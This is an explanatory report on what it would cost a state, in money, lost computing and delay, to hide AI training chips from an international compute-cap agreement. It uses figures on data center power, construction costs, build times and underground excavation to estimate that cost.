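# What it costs a state to hide AI computing from an international agreement

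## What would a cheating state have to hide?

Companies train an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the numbers inside it until it predicts well what comes next. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, done on thousands of specialized chips at once in large buildings called data centers. Over the past decade, more arithmetic has fairly regularly produced more capable models, so several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would cap the computing that anyone may use for training. No such agreement is in force.

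*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that other states could verify a cap because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them. The cap also gives states a reason to cheat, because a state that secretly exceeds it while others comply may end up with models that nobody else has. That state would have to hide its chips and the building, power supply and cooling they need. How much it would have to hide depends on where the agreement sets the cap.

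### What the agreements would limit

Computing is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a whole site. Speeds are easier to picture in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is any quantity of AI chips that together compute as fast as a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022 that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips run faster when they use fewer bits for each number, so a limit in FLOP is ambiguous unless the agreement specifies the precision.

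A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement bans, licenses or monitors an activity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four, all from 2025: the one by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

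| Proposal | Ban above (total FLOP) | License or monitor above (total FLOP) | Ban above (speed) | License or monitor above (speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000) |

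The strictest ban starts a thousand times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They acknowledge that existing models already exceed it, citing about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They also set a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training, the further training of a model that already exists. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. A ban fixed at 10²⁴ would therefore allow better models every year unless the parties lowered the threshold or also stopped that research, which their draft does restrict. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller and less conspicuous sites could violate a ban with a lower threshold.

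A state breaks a limit on total FLOP only by running its chips for long enough, but it can break a limit on computing speed just by owning too many chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. Under that rule, a secret data center would break the agreement as soon as it held more chips than that, even if it never trained anything.

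### How chips and days become a training run

Four quantities fix the size of a run:

> training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

The third factor, the fraction of rated speed achieved, is needed because chips rarely work at their rated speed for long. They wait for data from memory and from one another, and the run pauses when parts fail. If a secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents achieves 35 percent of its rated speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 million, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A site with 10,000 performs about 3 × 10²⁵ in the same time. The 35 percent is an assumption, and a later comparison with a real run suggests it is somewhat cautious.

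The same formula gives the time a site needs to cross each proposed ban.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Total in 100 days | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 days | 33 days | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 33 days | 11 months | 90 years |

A site of 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest that satellite images reliably reveal, would exceed Scher and colleagues' ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations within four days and Al Ramiah and colleagues' threshold in about a month. In 100 days it would do more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Even 1,000 chips would cross 10²⁴ in five weeks. The 16-chip rule fits these thresholds quite well, because 16 H100-equivalents would need about three weeks to reach 10²², where monitoring begins, but almost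 six years to reach 10²⁴.

Ten thousand chips, however, are too few to break a ban at 10²⁷, and even the 100,000-chip site has to run for most of a year. Aguirre's speed limit is the relevant one for a site of that size, because 100,000 H100-equivalents run exactly at it. Miotti and colleagues' limit is ten times lower.

### From chips to megawatts

A state that hides chips also has to hide the electricity they use, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat. Published figures for the power used by 100,000 H100s range from about 100 to 150 megawatts (MW), mostly because they include different things.

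Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Each chip's share of the server's processors, memory and fans, and of the network that links the servers, brings the computing equipment to about 1 kilowatt per chip. On that basis, Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW, so 100,000 would need 100 MW. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and other records, puts a facility's total power 20 to 50 percent above that of its computing equipment, mostly because of cooling. The ratio of the two, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is therefore 1.2 to 1.5, and a site with 100 MW of computing equipment would need 120 to 150 MW in total.

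These figures are capacities, and average power use is lower. Epoch AI finds that data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so a 150 MW site would typically draw 90 to 120 MW. A site used only for training would probably be near the top of that range. A state has to build enough power supply and cooling for the peak, so 150 MW is a fair, slightly pessimistic number for a site of 100,000 H100s.

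Newer chips change it, though not always in the cheater's favor. Epoch AI's estimates for four large sites, including the one in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, allow a comparison of the computing equipment alone:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power of computing equipment | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 0.81 |
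| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.27 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.10 |

With hardware like that at Colossus 2 or Abilene, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 81 to 85 MW for the computers and, at a PUE of 1.5, less than 130 MW in all. With the Huawei Ascend chips used at Horinger, the same computing would need 210 MW for the computers and about 315 MW in all. A state that could get only chips like these for its secret site would have about two and a half times as much heat to get rid of. This may matter more than any difference in digging technique, and it means that export controls on chips also make secret computing harder to hide.

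### How this compares with the frontier

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts it at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, and warns that both figures are estimates because the companies publish no details. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) credits the Astra figure to the New York Times. OpenAI described Astra as its largest run, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

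These figures allow a check on the 35 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days, which implies that each chip averaged about 1.0 to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips were Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell type, and Infobae's figure of 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 comes to 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At Abilene's 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, each chip counts as about 2.4 H100s, so the run would have achieved between 40 and 55 percent of its rated speed. The check is weak, because whoever estimated the run's total operations may have started from the same chip count and duration. Still, it suggests that 35 percent is not a generous assumption for a secret site, compared with the best open ones.

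Frontier-scale training means a run about as large as the largest known at the time, which in late 2026 is about 10²⁷ FLOP. The site of 100,000 H100-equivalents falls short, reaching about a third of Astra's total in 100 days. To match Astra in 100 days at 35 percent utilization, a state would need about 330,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw some 500 MW on H100-class hardware. The threshold is also rising, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects 400,000 chips for the next generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae estimates that such an installation would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, eight times the power of the 150 MW site.

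Published figures for training compute also understate the chips needed to develop a model. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that Epoch AI's figures count only the final run and leave out the experiments that come before it. A secret program would need computing for experiments too, though less if it could copy published or stolen methods instead of finding its own.

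Whether 100,000 H100-equivalents is a lot depends on who is hiding them. The world's stock passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A secret site of 100,000 would use less than 1 percent of that stock and have about a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10 percent to China. If China holds a tenth of the January stock, or 1.5 million, the site would tie up one-fifteenth of its supply. It would also be bigger than Horinger, which Bogaart and colleagues list among China's largest data centers. Nearly every other country would first have trouble getting the chips at all.

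### Two routes, and the price of hiding

A state could cheat in two ways. It could build a hidden site, a data center it keeps secret from the other parties, or it could divert a declared site, one it has reported and opened to whatever checks the agreement provides, to work the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten make much the same distinction, between hidden capacity and escape from the control regime, and add the problem of newly made chips that never enter the regime. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also treat finding chips and checking what known chips do as separate tasks. To find chips, they would rather track them from the factory than search for secret buildings. They expect covert data centers to be hard to detect, and they note that it is increasingly possible for several modest sites to train one model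 together.

The two routes leave different traces. Diversion needs no new building or power plant, but inspectors know where the chips are and may be monitoring their use. A hidden site avoids inspectors but must still evade national technical means, the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that a state uses to check on others without their help. Since a large new load on the public network would be hard to explain, the builders may also need off-grid power, generated only for the site and not connected to that network.

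The concealment penalty is what all this costs compared with building openly. The comparison is with the same chips in an ordinary data center, so the price of the chips themselves does not count. It has three parts:

- **Extra money**, for things an open site would not need, such as excavation or a private power plant.
- **Lost computing**, when a hidden site gets less work out of the same resources. If a state can supply only 150 MW without being noticed, a PUE of 1.5 leaves 100 MW for computers, or about 100,000 H100s. If hiding the cooling pushes the PUE to 2.0, it leaves 75 MW and a quarter of the chips go dark.
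- **Delay**, both before the first chip runs and during training. A fall from 35 to 25 percent of rated speed stretches a 100-day run to 140 days.

A state can trade money, computing and time against one another. It can make up for lost computing with more chips, if it has the power for them, or with a longer run, and it can sometimes shorten construction by paying more. The same loss may therefore appear as money, FLOP or months, and adding all three without care will count it more than once.

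## What does an ordinary AI data center cost, and how long does it take to build?

Measuring the concealment penalty requires knowing the cost and construction time of the same site built openly. Companies have built dozens of large AI data centers since 2024, and researchers have tracked them closely enough to give fairly good figures for both.

### What a megawatt costs

Builders usually quote costs per megawatt, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment. Of this, $26 million pays for the servers and the network that links them, and $12 million pays for the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, the land and the utility connections.

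Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, give a finer breakdown for American sites. Installing one rack, a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, costs about $4.5 million. The rack itself accounts for $3 million, electrical systems for $530,000, cooling for $380,000, the building for $240,000, land for $120,000 and everything else for $240,000. The breakdown assumes that the site buys its electricity, so it leaves out any private power plant.

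The table below combines the two estimates for a site with 100 MW of computing equipment, enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 156 kilowatts per rack, so one megawatt powers 6.4 racks, which cost $19 million. The network line is the remainder of Epoch AI's $26 million, and part of it may just reflect a disagreement about server prices. The construction lines divide Epoch AI's $12 million in the proportions that Carpinelli and colleagues give.

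| Item | Per MW of computing equipment | Site with 100 MW of computing equipment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including AI chips | $19 million | $1.9 billion | 50% |
| Network and other computing hardware | $7 million | $700 million | 18% |
| Electrical plant | $4.2 million | $420 million | 11% |
| Cooling plant | $3.0 million | $300 million | 8% |
| Building | $1.9 million | $190 million | 5% |
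| Land | $1.0 million | $100 million | 3% |
| Other construction | $1.9 million | $190 million | 5% |
| Total | $38 million | $3.8 billion | 100% |

A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reasonably cost anywhere from $3.3 billion to $5.3 billion. The low figure scales down the cost of xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists at $9.1 billion for 278,000 H100-equivalents. The high figure is the cost of xAI's older site in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists at $5.3 billion for 100,000 H100s.

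Most of that gap comes from power. Epoch AI, working largely from manufacturers' specifications, puts the computing equipment for Colossus 1's first 100,000 chips at 139 MW, or 1.4 kilowatts per H100. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, use a figure calibrated on real training loads, which is close to the 1 kilowatt per chip assumed here. They design a 100,000-chip site for 131 MW in total. The 150 MW site allows for more cooling than Epoch AI's cost model does, and scaling up the electrical and cooling plant to match would add about $130 million.

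### How much of the bill goes on computers

Servers and networking make up about two-thirds of the cost in several estimates. Carpinelli and colleagues get 67 percent for the rack alone. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a 1 GW site with Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips to have about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That comes to 69 percent of the $47 billion total. Bank of America's estimate is higher, at about 80 percent, as reported in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

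A hidden site needs the same computers as an open one, so concealment mainly affects the other $1.2 billion. If hiding doubled the cost of everything except the computers, the whole site would cost about 32 percent more, or 20 percent more using Bank of America's cost breakdown. Computers make up most of the cost, so even a large increase in construction costs raises the total by a much smaller percentage.

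The building shell, which is the part that digging would replace, is one of the smaller items at about $190 million. The electrical and cooling equipment together cost $720 million, which is most of the construction budget. Cooling accounts for $300 million of that, or 25 percent of construction costs without the computers. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) gives a similar share, putting mechanical systems, which are mostly cooling, at 22 to 33 percent. The electrical and cooling equipment is also what satellites can most easily see.

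These are American prices, and a state such as China would pay different ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW site costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, before any hardware. But with Huawei's chips, the example site would need 210 MW of computing equipment. Building for that would cost about $1.3 billion at ChinaTalk's price for China, compared with $1.0 billion for a 100 MW American site. The hardware is probably more expensive too. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 costs about $8 million and is nearly twice as fast as the Nvidia rack, which makes each unit of computing at least a third more expensive. China's lower construction costs therefore don't make up for its inferior chips, even before counting the cost of hiding them.

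### What it costs to run

Running costs are small next to the purchase price. Carpinelli and colleagues put them at $190,000 per rack per year, made up of $105,000 for electricity, $25,000 for maintenance, $20,000 for network charges and $40,000 for other items. A 100 MW site would hold about 640 racks and cost around $120 million a year to run, or 3 percent of what it cost to build.

Electricity accounts for $67 million of that, though a site that trains continuously would use more. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes for American industrial users, electricity for a site drawing 120 MW on average would cost about $88 million a year.

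The larger annual cost is the declining value of the chips. Epoch AI spreads each purchase over its useful life, with interest, and counts 24 percent of the price of the servers and 13 percent of the price of the facility as a cost each year. Applying these rates to the prices in the table gives about $620 million a year for the computers and $160 million for the rest. Epoch AI's total, including electricity and staff, is $8.5 million per megawatt per year. It rises to about $13 million if the chips are replaced after three years and falls to about $7 million if they are replaced after seven.

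A hidden site may have to generate its own electricity at a higher price. Paying double for power would cost it less than $100 million a year, whereas leaving the chips idle for a year would waste about $620 million of their value.

### How long the open sites took

Researchers can date data center construction quite well from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI dates the start to when land clearing or construction first appears in either source. It usually assumes that a site begins operating 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, but detailed ones are sporadic, so the dates can be off by weeks.

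The fastest case, and the closest match to the example site, is Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis. According to Epoch AI, work began on April 24, 2024, and 25,000 H100s were running by August 11. The site had 100,000 by September 2, after 131 days, and 200,000 by the following February. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) gives 122 days and describes the site as built "from scratch", but xAI converted an old Electrolux factory, so it avoided much of the construction work.

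xAI also avoided waiting for the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reproduces a map from the local utility, dated July 2024, that marks an existing 8 MW substation and a much larger one still to come. Only in May 2025 did the utility report supplying 150 MW, with another 150 MW due that autumn. In the meantime xAI ran gas turbines on the site. Photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35 of them, although the permits on offer covered 15.

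A state could hardly copy this in secret, because xAI saved time with a large existing building and with turbines and chillers standing in the open. Other sites took longer:

| Site | Start of the count | What was running at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Work on an existing factory | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 4 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Land clearing beside an existing building | 278,000 H100-equivalents | 8 months |
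| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Start of construction | First phase, 147 MW | 13 to 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Start of construction | Nearly 500 MW | Within 18 months |
| Ajman, United Arab Emirates | Groundbreaking, October 2024 | Initial phase of a planned 100 MW | 26 months (company's forecast) |
| Colt, Mumbai | Purchase of the land | 100 MW | 6 years |

The range for Abilene reflects two counts from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Abilene's first phase is almost exactly the size of the 150 MW site. Ajman shows why company announcements make a poor baseline. Its developer, Khazna, promised in October 2024 to finish within 15 months. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but satellite images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and Khazna had already moved its forecast to December 2026. Such delays seem to be common. According to SynMax's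 *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027*, nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 GW were once due to open in 2026, but only about 200, totaling 10 GW, are now likely to do so.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues looked at the 20 American projects in Epoch AI's data that had start dates. Sites with their own power took an average of 13 months to begin operating, and sites that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers suspected that Epoch AI's list favored large, fast projects and that queues would lengthen, so they used 18 and 30 months in their own model, plus a year to bring the whole 100 MW into use. Those figures are a sensible baseline for the example site. Build times for gigawatt-scale campuses vary more, from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

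### What holds the builders up

Power causes most of the delay:

- **Land and permits** can take weeks or years, depending on the government. Abilene received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. A state that wants a secret site can presumably give itself permission, so this step may be faster than for a company.
- **Grid connection** can take more than five years in some American regions, according to Newkirk and colleagues. Part of the trouble is that new power plants also wait to connect, for an average of five years in 2023 compared with less than two in the early 2000s.
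- **Transformers**, which step high-voltage electricity down to a usable level, now take more than two years on average in North America and sometimes five. Before the pandemic the wait was about a year. Manufacturers build the large ones to order.
- **Gas turbines** let a site avoid the grid, but they have queues of their own. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues heard two to three years or more for turbines of about 50 MW and above, and shorter waits for small ones. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, says it has sold out through 2028.
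- **Chips** usually arrive last, so a company doesn't pay for most of its hardware until the building is nearly ready.

A state could shorten some of these waits by ordering its own factories to serve it first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues credit the United Arab Emirates' fast construction partly to officials who can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI sites. A state that imports its turbines and transformers would have to wait in the same queues as other buyers, and its order would leave a record with a foreign supplier.

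### What a year's delay is worth

Companies pay a lot for speed, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried to estimate how much. They modeled an illustrative 100 MW American data center with GB200 chips over 12 years of operation and estimated its value afterwards. They assumed that it rents out its chips at $10 per hour at first, that 70 percent are in use on average, that prices fall as newer chips appear, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. They discounted future income by 6 percent a year, roughly what it costs large technology companies to raise money.

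The site is worth about $10 billion over its life, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the loss from opening late as follows:

| Change | Loss over the site's life |
|---|---|
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| 1-year delay | $543 million |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |

The losses rise unevenly because the model discounts by whole years, as the authors acknowledge. They also call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private.

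In the model, a one-year delay costs $543 million, far less than a year of income, because it mostly moves the site's income and expenses a year into the future. The site earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity, or more than $2 billion over a year. Pushing $10 billion back by a year at a 6 percent discount rate costs about $570 million, which is close to the model's estimate.

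A government training a model in secret has no customers for the hidden site's computing and doesn't need the project to earn back its cost of capital, so a cost of this kind would probably not deter it. Even at face value, $543 million is about 14 percent of the $3.8 billion it would spend on the site.

A company loses money during construction if it already owns the chips, because they age whether or not they run. It can avoid this by buying them near the end. A state that has to set chips aside before an agreement starts tracking them may have to store them throughout construction, at a cost of roughly $620 million a year.

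If the example site were delayed by a year, it would also lose slightly more computing than GPT-6 Astra's whole training run is estimated to have used. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the benefits of gaining computing early compound, because a developer can use better models to help build the next ones. That argument doesn't depend on revenue, so it applies to a government as much as to a company.

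## What does it cost to put a data center deep underground?

Digging is the easiest part of the concealment penalty to price, because engineers have been cutting large halls into rock for decades to hold power stations, waterworks and military command posts. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, the digging would probably cost a few hundred million dollars, which is small compared with the $2.6 billion for the computers and their network. It would also take a year or two, a delay that a state can't easily avoid by spending more. The cost and the time both depend on how much rock has to be removed.

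### How much rock

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 m² of floor. At that density, the 150 MW site needs 30,000 m², or about four football pitches. The halls must be taller than the servers require, to fit pipes, cables, lifting gear and an arched roof that carries the rock above. At an average height of 10 m, their volume is 300,000 m³. Access tunnels, ventilation shafts and separate rooms for electrical and cooling equipment might double that. A first estimate is therefore 300,000 to 600,000 m³, though the upper end is generous because the 2,000 m² figure already includes some of that equipment.

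The best check is Lefdal, a commercial data center in a former olivine mine on the west coast of Norway. According to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), its standard data hall is a 12 m high building inside the mine, with up to 800 m² for racks on each floor and a capacity of 10 to 15 MW. Each building therefore takes up about 10,000 m³, and seven to ten of them could hold the example site's 100 MW of computers. The caverns have to be bigger than the buildings, and Lefdal also uses a whole level of the mine for power and network equipment. The transformers are in separate mountain halls, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center*. Even if all this tripled the volume, the total would be only 200,000 to 300,000 m³.

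Modern racks need even less floor. If each rack takes up about 5 m², including a share of the aisles, the site's 640 racks would cover 3,200 m². They would fit easily in the Gjøvik Olympic hall, a Norwegian ice hockey arena inside a mountain. The hall is 61 m wide, 91 m long and 25 m high, according to the *Hong Kong Underground Space Study Executive Summary* by the city's Civil Engineering and Development Department. Lefdal already supports liquid-cooled racks that draw 300 kilowatts, about twice the figure assumed here. But packing the chips more tightly does little to shrink the transformers, batteries, pumps and heat exchangers, because their size depends on the total power.

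Iron Mountain's page *W. Pennsylvania data center (WPA-1)* lists 330,000 square feet (about 31,000 m²) of floor space and 15.5 MW of power capacity for the company's older site in a former limestone mine at Boyers. That is ten times as much floor per megawatt as Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. But Iron Mountain took over far more of the mine than its computers needed, so the figure is a poor guide to how much space a purpose-built cavern would need.

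A volume of 300,000 m³ is therefore a fair estimate for the example site, and 600,000 m³ is a cautious upper limit. A site with Huawei's chips, which use a lot of power, could reach that limit. Neither figure includes a private power plant, which would need its own caverns if the state also put it underground.

### What the rock costs

Hong Kong has steep hills, strong granite and very expensive land, so its government has studied the cost of building caverns. In about 2011, its Civil Engineering and Development Department (CEDD) estimated that excavation and temporary support cost HK$1,500 to HK$2,000 per cubic meter, or roughly US$190 to US$260. A permanent concrete lining raised the total to HK$2,500 to HK$3,500, or US$320 to US$450.

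These prices leave out what builders call preliminaries, such as setting up the site and supervising the work. They are also 15 years old. If construction prices have risen by half since then and preliminaries add another third, the cost doubles. Both adjustments are assumptions, but they are unlikely to be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

| | 300,000 m³ | 600,000 m³ |
|---|---|---|
| Excavation and temporary support, 2011 prices | $58–77 million | $115–154 million |
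| Excavation and concrete lining, 2011 prices | $96–135 million | $190–270 million |
| Excavation and lining, doubled as above | $190–270 million | $385–540 million |
| Doubled cost as a share of the $2.6 billion for computers and network | 7–10% | 15–21% |
| Doubled cost as a share of the whole $3.8 billion open site | 5–7% | 10–14% |

A state could save money by leaving out the lining. Norwegian builders traditionally supported caverns with sprayed concrete and steel dowels instead, and CEDD suggests the same for less critical areas. But the lining also keeps out water and falling rock, so leaving it out would make little sense in a room holding almost $2 billion worth of chips.

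Bad geology could add much more to the cost than the lining does. CEDD treats sedimentary and metamorphic rock as having very low suitability for caverns because digging in it is harder and more expensive. CEDD also avoids faults and the ground beneath reservoirs. A small country may have no sound granite, while a large one has plenty, though not necessarily near a power supply or a suitable place to get rid of heat.

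The state would still have to fit out the cavern. It would still pay part of the $190 million that a building shell costs at an open site, since Lefdal puts up a separate building in each of its halls, and it would also need the $720 million of electrical and cooling plant. Nobody seems to have published how much more it costs to install such plant underground. If it cost a quarter more, the extra would be $180 million, almost as much as the lowest estimate for digging. Adding $180 million to the highest estimate for digging gives an extra cost of about $720 million, or 19 percent of the cost of the open site.

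### How fast crews can dig

In hard rock, crews usually dig by drilling and blasting. They drill a pattern of holes into the face (the exposed rock at the end of the tunnel), fill them with explosives and set them off. After the ventilation clears the fumes, they load the broken rock onto trucks and secure the roof with bolts and sprayed concrete before drilling again. Each cycle moves the face forward by a few meters, so the pace depends on how quickly a crew completes each cycle and how many faces it can work at once.

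Suppose each face measures 80 m² and advances 4 m a day, 25 days a month. These figures are reasonable for good rock, but poor rock could easily halve them. One face then yields 8,000 m³ a month, or 100 m of tunnel. With only one entrance, a project has to dig the tunnel to the halls before it can open several faces. BeBeez describes Lefdal as 700 m inside its mountain, and a tunnel of that length would take seven months to dig from one end. The table allows for this delay.

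| Working faces once the access tunnel is finished | Time for 300,000 m³ | Time for 600,000 m³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 months | 75 months |
| 4 | 15 months | 24 months |
| 8 | 11 months | 16 months |

Doubling the number of excavation faces from four to eight saves only four to eight months, because the access tunnel takes just as long to dig. A second entrance would save more time but require another hole in the hillside.

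Removing the broken rock also limits the pace. The site would produce 0.8 to 1.6 million tonnes of it. Eight faces working at the assumed rate would produce about 6,900 tonnes a day, or 345 loads for a 20-tonne truck, so a truck would have to leave about every four minutes around the clock. The same tunnel has to carry explosives, concrete, workers and fresh air the other way. With a single entrance, eight faces is probably near the point where adding more would only lengthen the queue of trucks.

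Crews can fit out the first halls while they dig the last, but they can't install expensive electronics next to active blasting. If the state already had its chips in storage, they would lose $620 million in value each year, more than the highest estimate for the digging itself.

### What earlier builders managed

Underground construction on this scale has precedents. CEDD reports that Helsinki, a medium-sized city, has more than 400 underground premises with a total volume of about 9.5 million m³. The example site would equal 3 to 6 percent of that total. The Gjøvik hall, treated as a simple box, has a volume of about 140,000 m³, roughly half the smaller estimate for the example site.

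Military and nuclear projects come closer to what a secretive state would build. The figures below for Cheyenne Mountain, the 816 plant and the hydropower stations are those usually given in histories of the projects, with volumes calculated from tonnages or dimensions where necessary.

| Site | Approximate volume | Years | Cost at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado (command post) | 240,000 m³ | 1961 to 1967 | $142 million |
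| 816 plant, Chongqing, China (plutonium reactor, never finished) | 1.5 million m³ | 1967 to 1984 | 746 million yuan |
| Dinorwig, Wales (hydropower) | 210,000 m³ for the machine hall alone | 1974 to 1984 | £425 million for the whole station |

Cheyenne Mountain, the closest match in volume, took about six years to build. Miller (2026) writes in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* that it began operating in 1967 and that such fortresses are difficult and expensive to build. Even if the digging took only the first three years, it averaged less than 7,000 m³ a month, slightly below the rate assumed above for a single modern excavation face.

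The Cheyenne Mountain complex cost $142 million, or about $600 per cubic meter, in 1960s dollars. Consumer prices in the United States have risen about tenfold since then, so that is about $6,000 per cubic meter today, at least six times the highest adjusted Hong Kong price. At that rate, the caverns for the example site would cost $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion, or about 70 to 140 percent of the cost of the computers and their network. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the $142 million also paid for blast doors, steel buildings mounted on springs, and communications equipment. A hidden data center would need most of those features only if it also had to survive an attack.

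The 816 plant shows how much a determined government can build with a lot of labor. More than 60,000 soldiers worked on it, and the digging took about eight years, at roughly 16,000 m³ a month. The finished spaces have about 104,000 m² of floor, more than three times what the example site needs. The work cost about 500 yuan per cubic meter, which looks cheap, but soldiers' wages and a fixed exchange rate make converting that into today's dollars almost meaningless. China abandoned the plant in 1984, before it produced anything, which illustrates the risk that a state will no longer need such a slow project by the time it is finished.

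Hydropower projects are a better guide to how fast rock can be dug out now. The Baihetan station in southwestern China has two underground powerhouses and a network of tunnels, and its builders removed about 25 million m³ of rock. Spread over eight years, that would be about 260,000 m³ a month, enough to dig the smaller version of the example site in five or six weeks. But the builders had many entrances and no reason to keep the work quiet. China's digging capacity would therefore not hold up a hidden site. The length of the access tunnel and the number of trucks that could use it would matter more.

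### Reusing a mine

Most underground data centers occupy caves, mines or military shelters that already existed, according to Miller. Pionen, a data center about 30 m below Stockholm, began as a civil defense bunker in 1943. Miners worked the limestone at Boyers from 1902 until the early 1950s, and Iron Mountain later turned the empty space into storage. In Kansas City, companies quarried limestone for road building and left behind more than 2.3 million m² of underground space, according to CEDD. The value of the rock covered the cost of digging, and warehouses, offices and factories later moved in.

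There don't seem to be any public unit costs for converting a mine into a data center, but the Hong Kong prices allow a rough estimate. Lined caverns cost HK$1,000 to HK$1,500 more per cubic meter than unlined ones. If a mine already had halls of the right size and shape that only needed lining, the work would cost about $75 million to $230 million after the same doubling. That would save perhaps $115 million to $310 million compared with a new cavern, or 3 to 8 percent of the cost of the open site. Skipping a year or more of excavation would matter much more than this saving.

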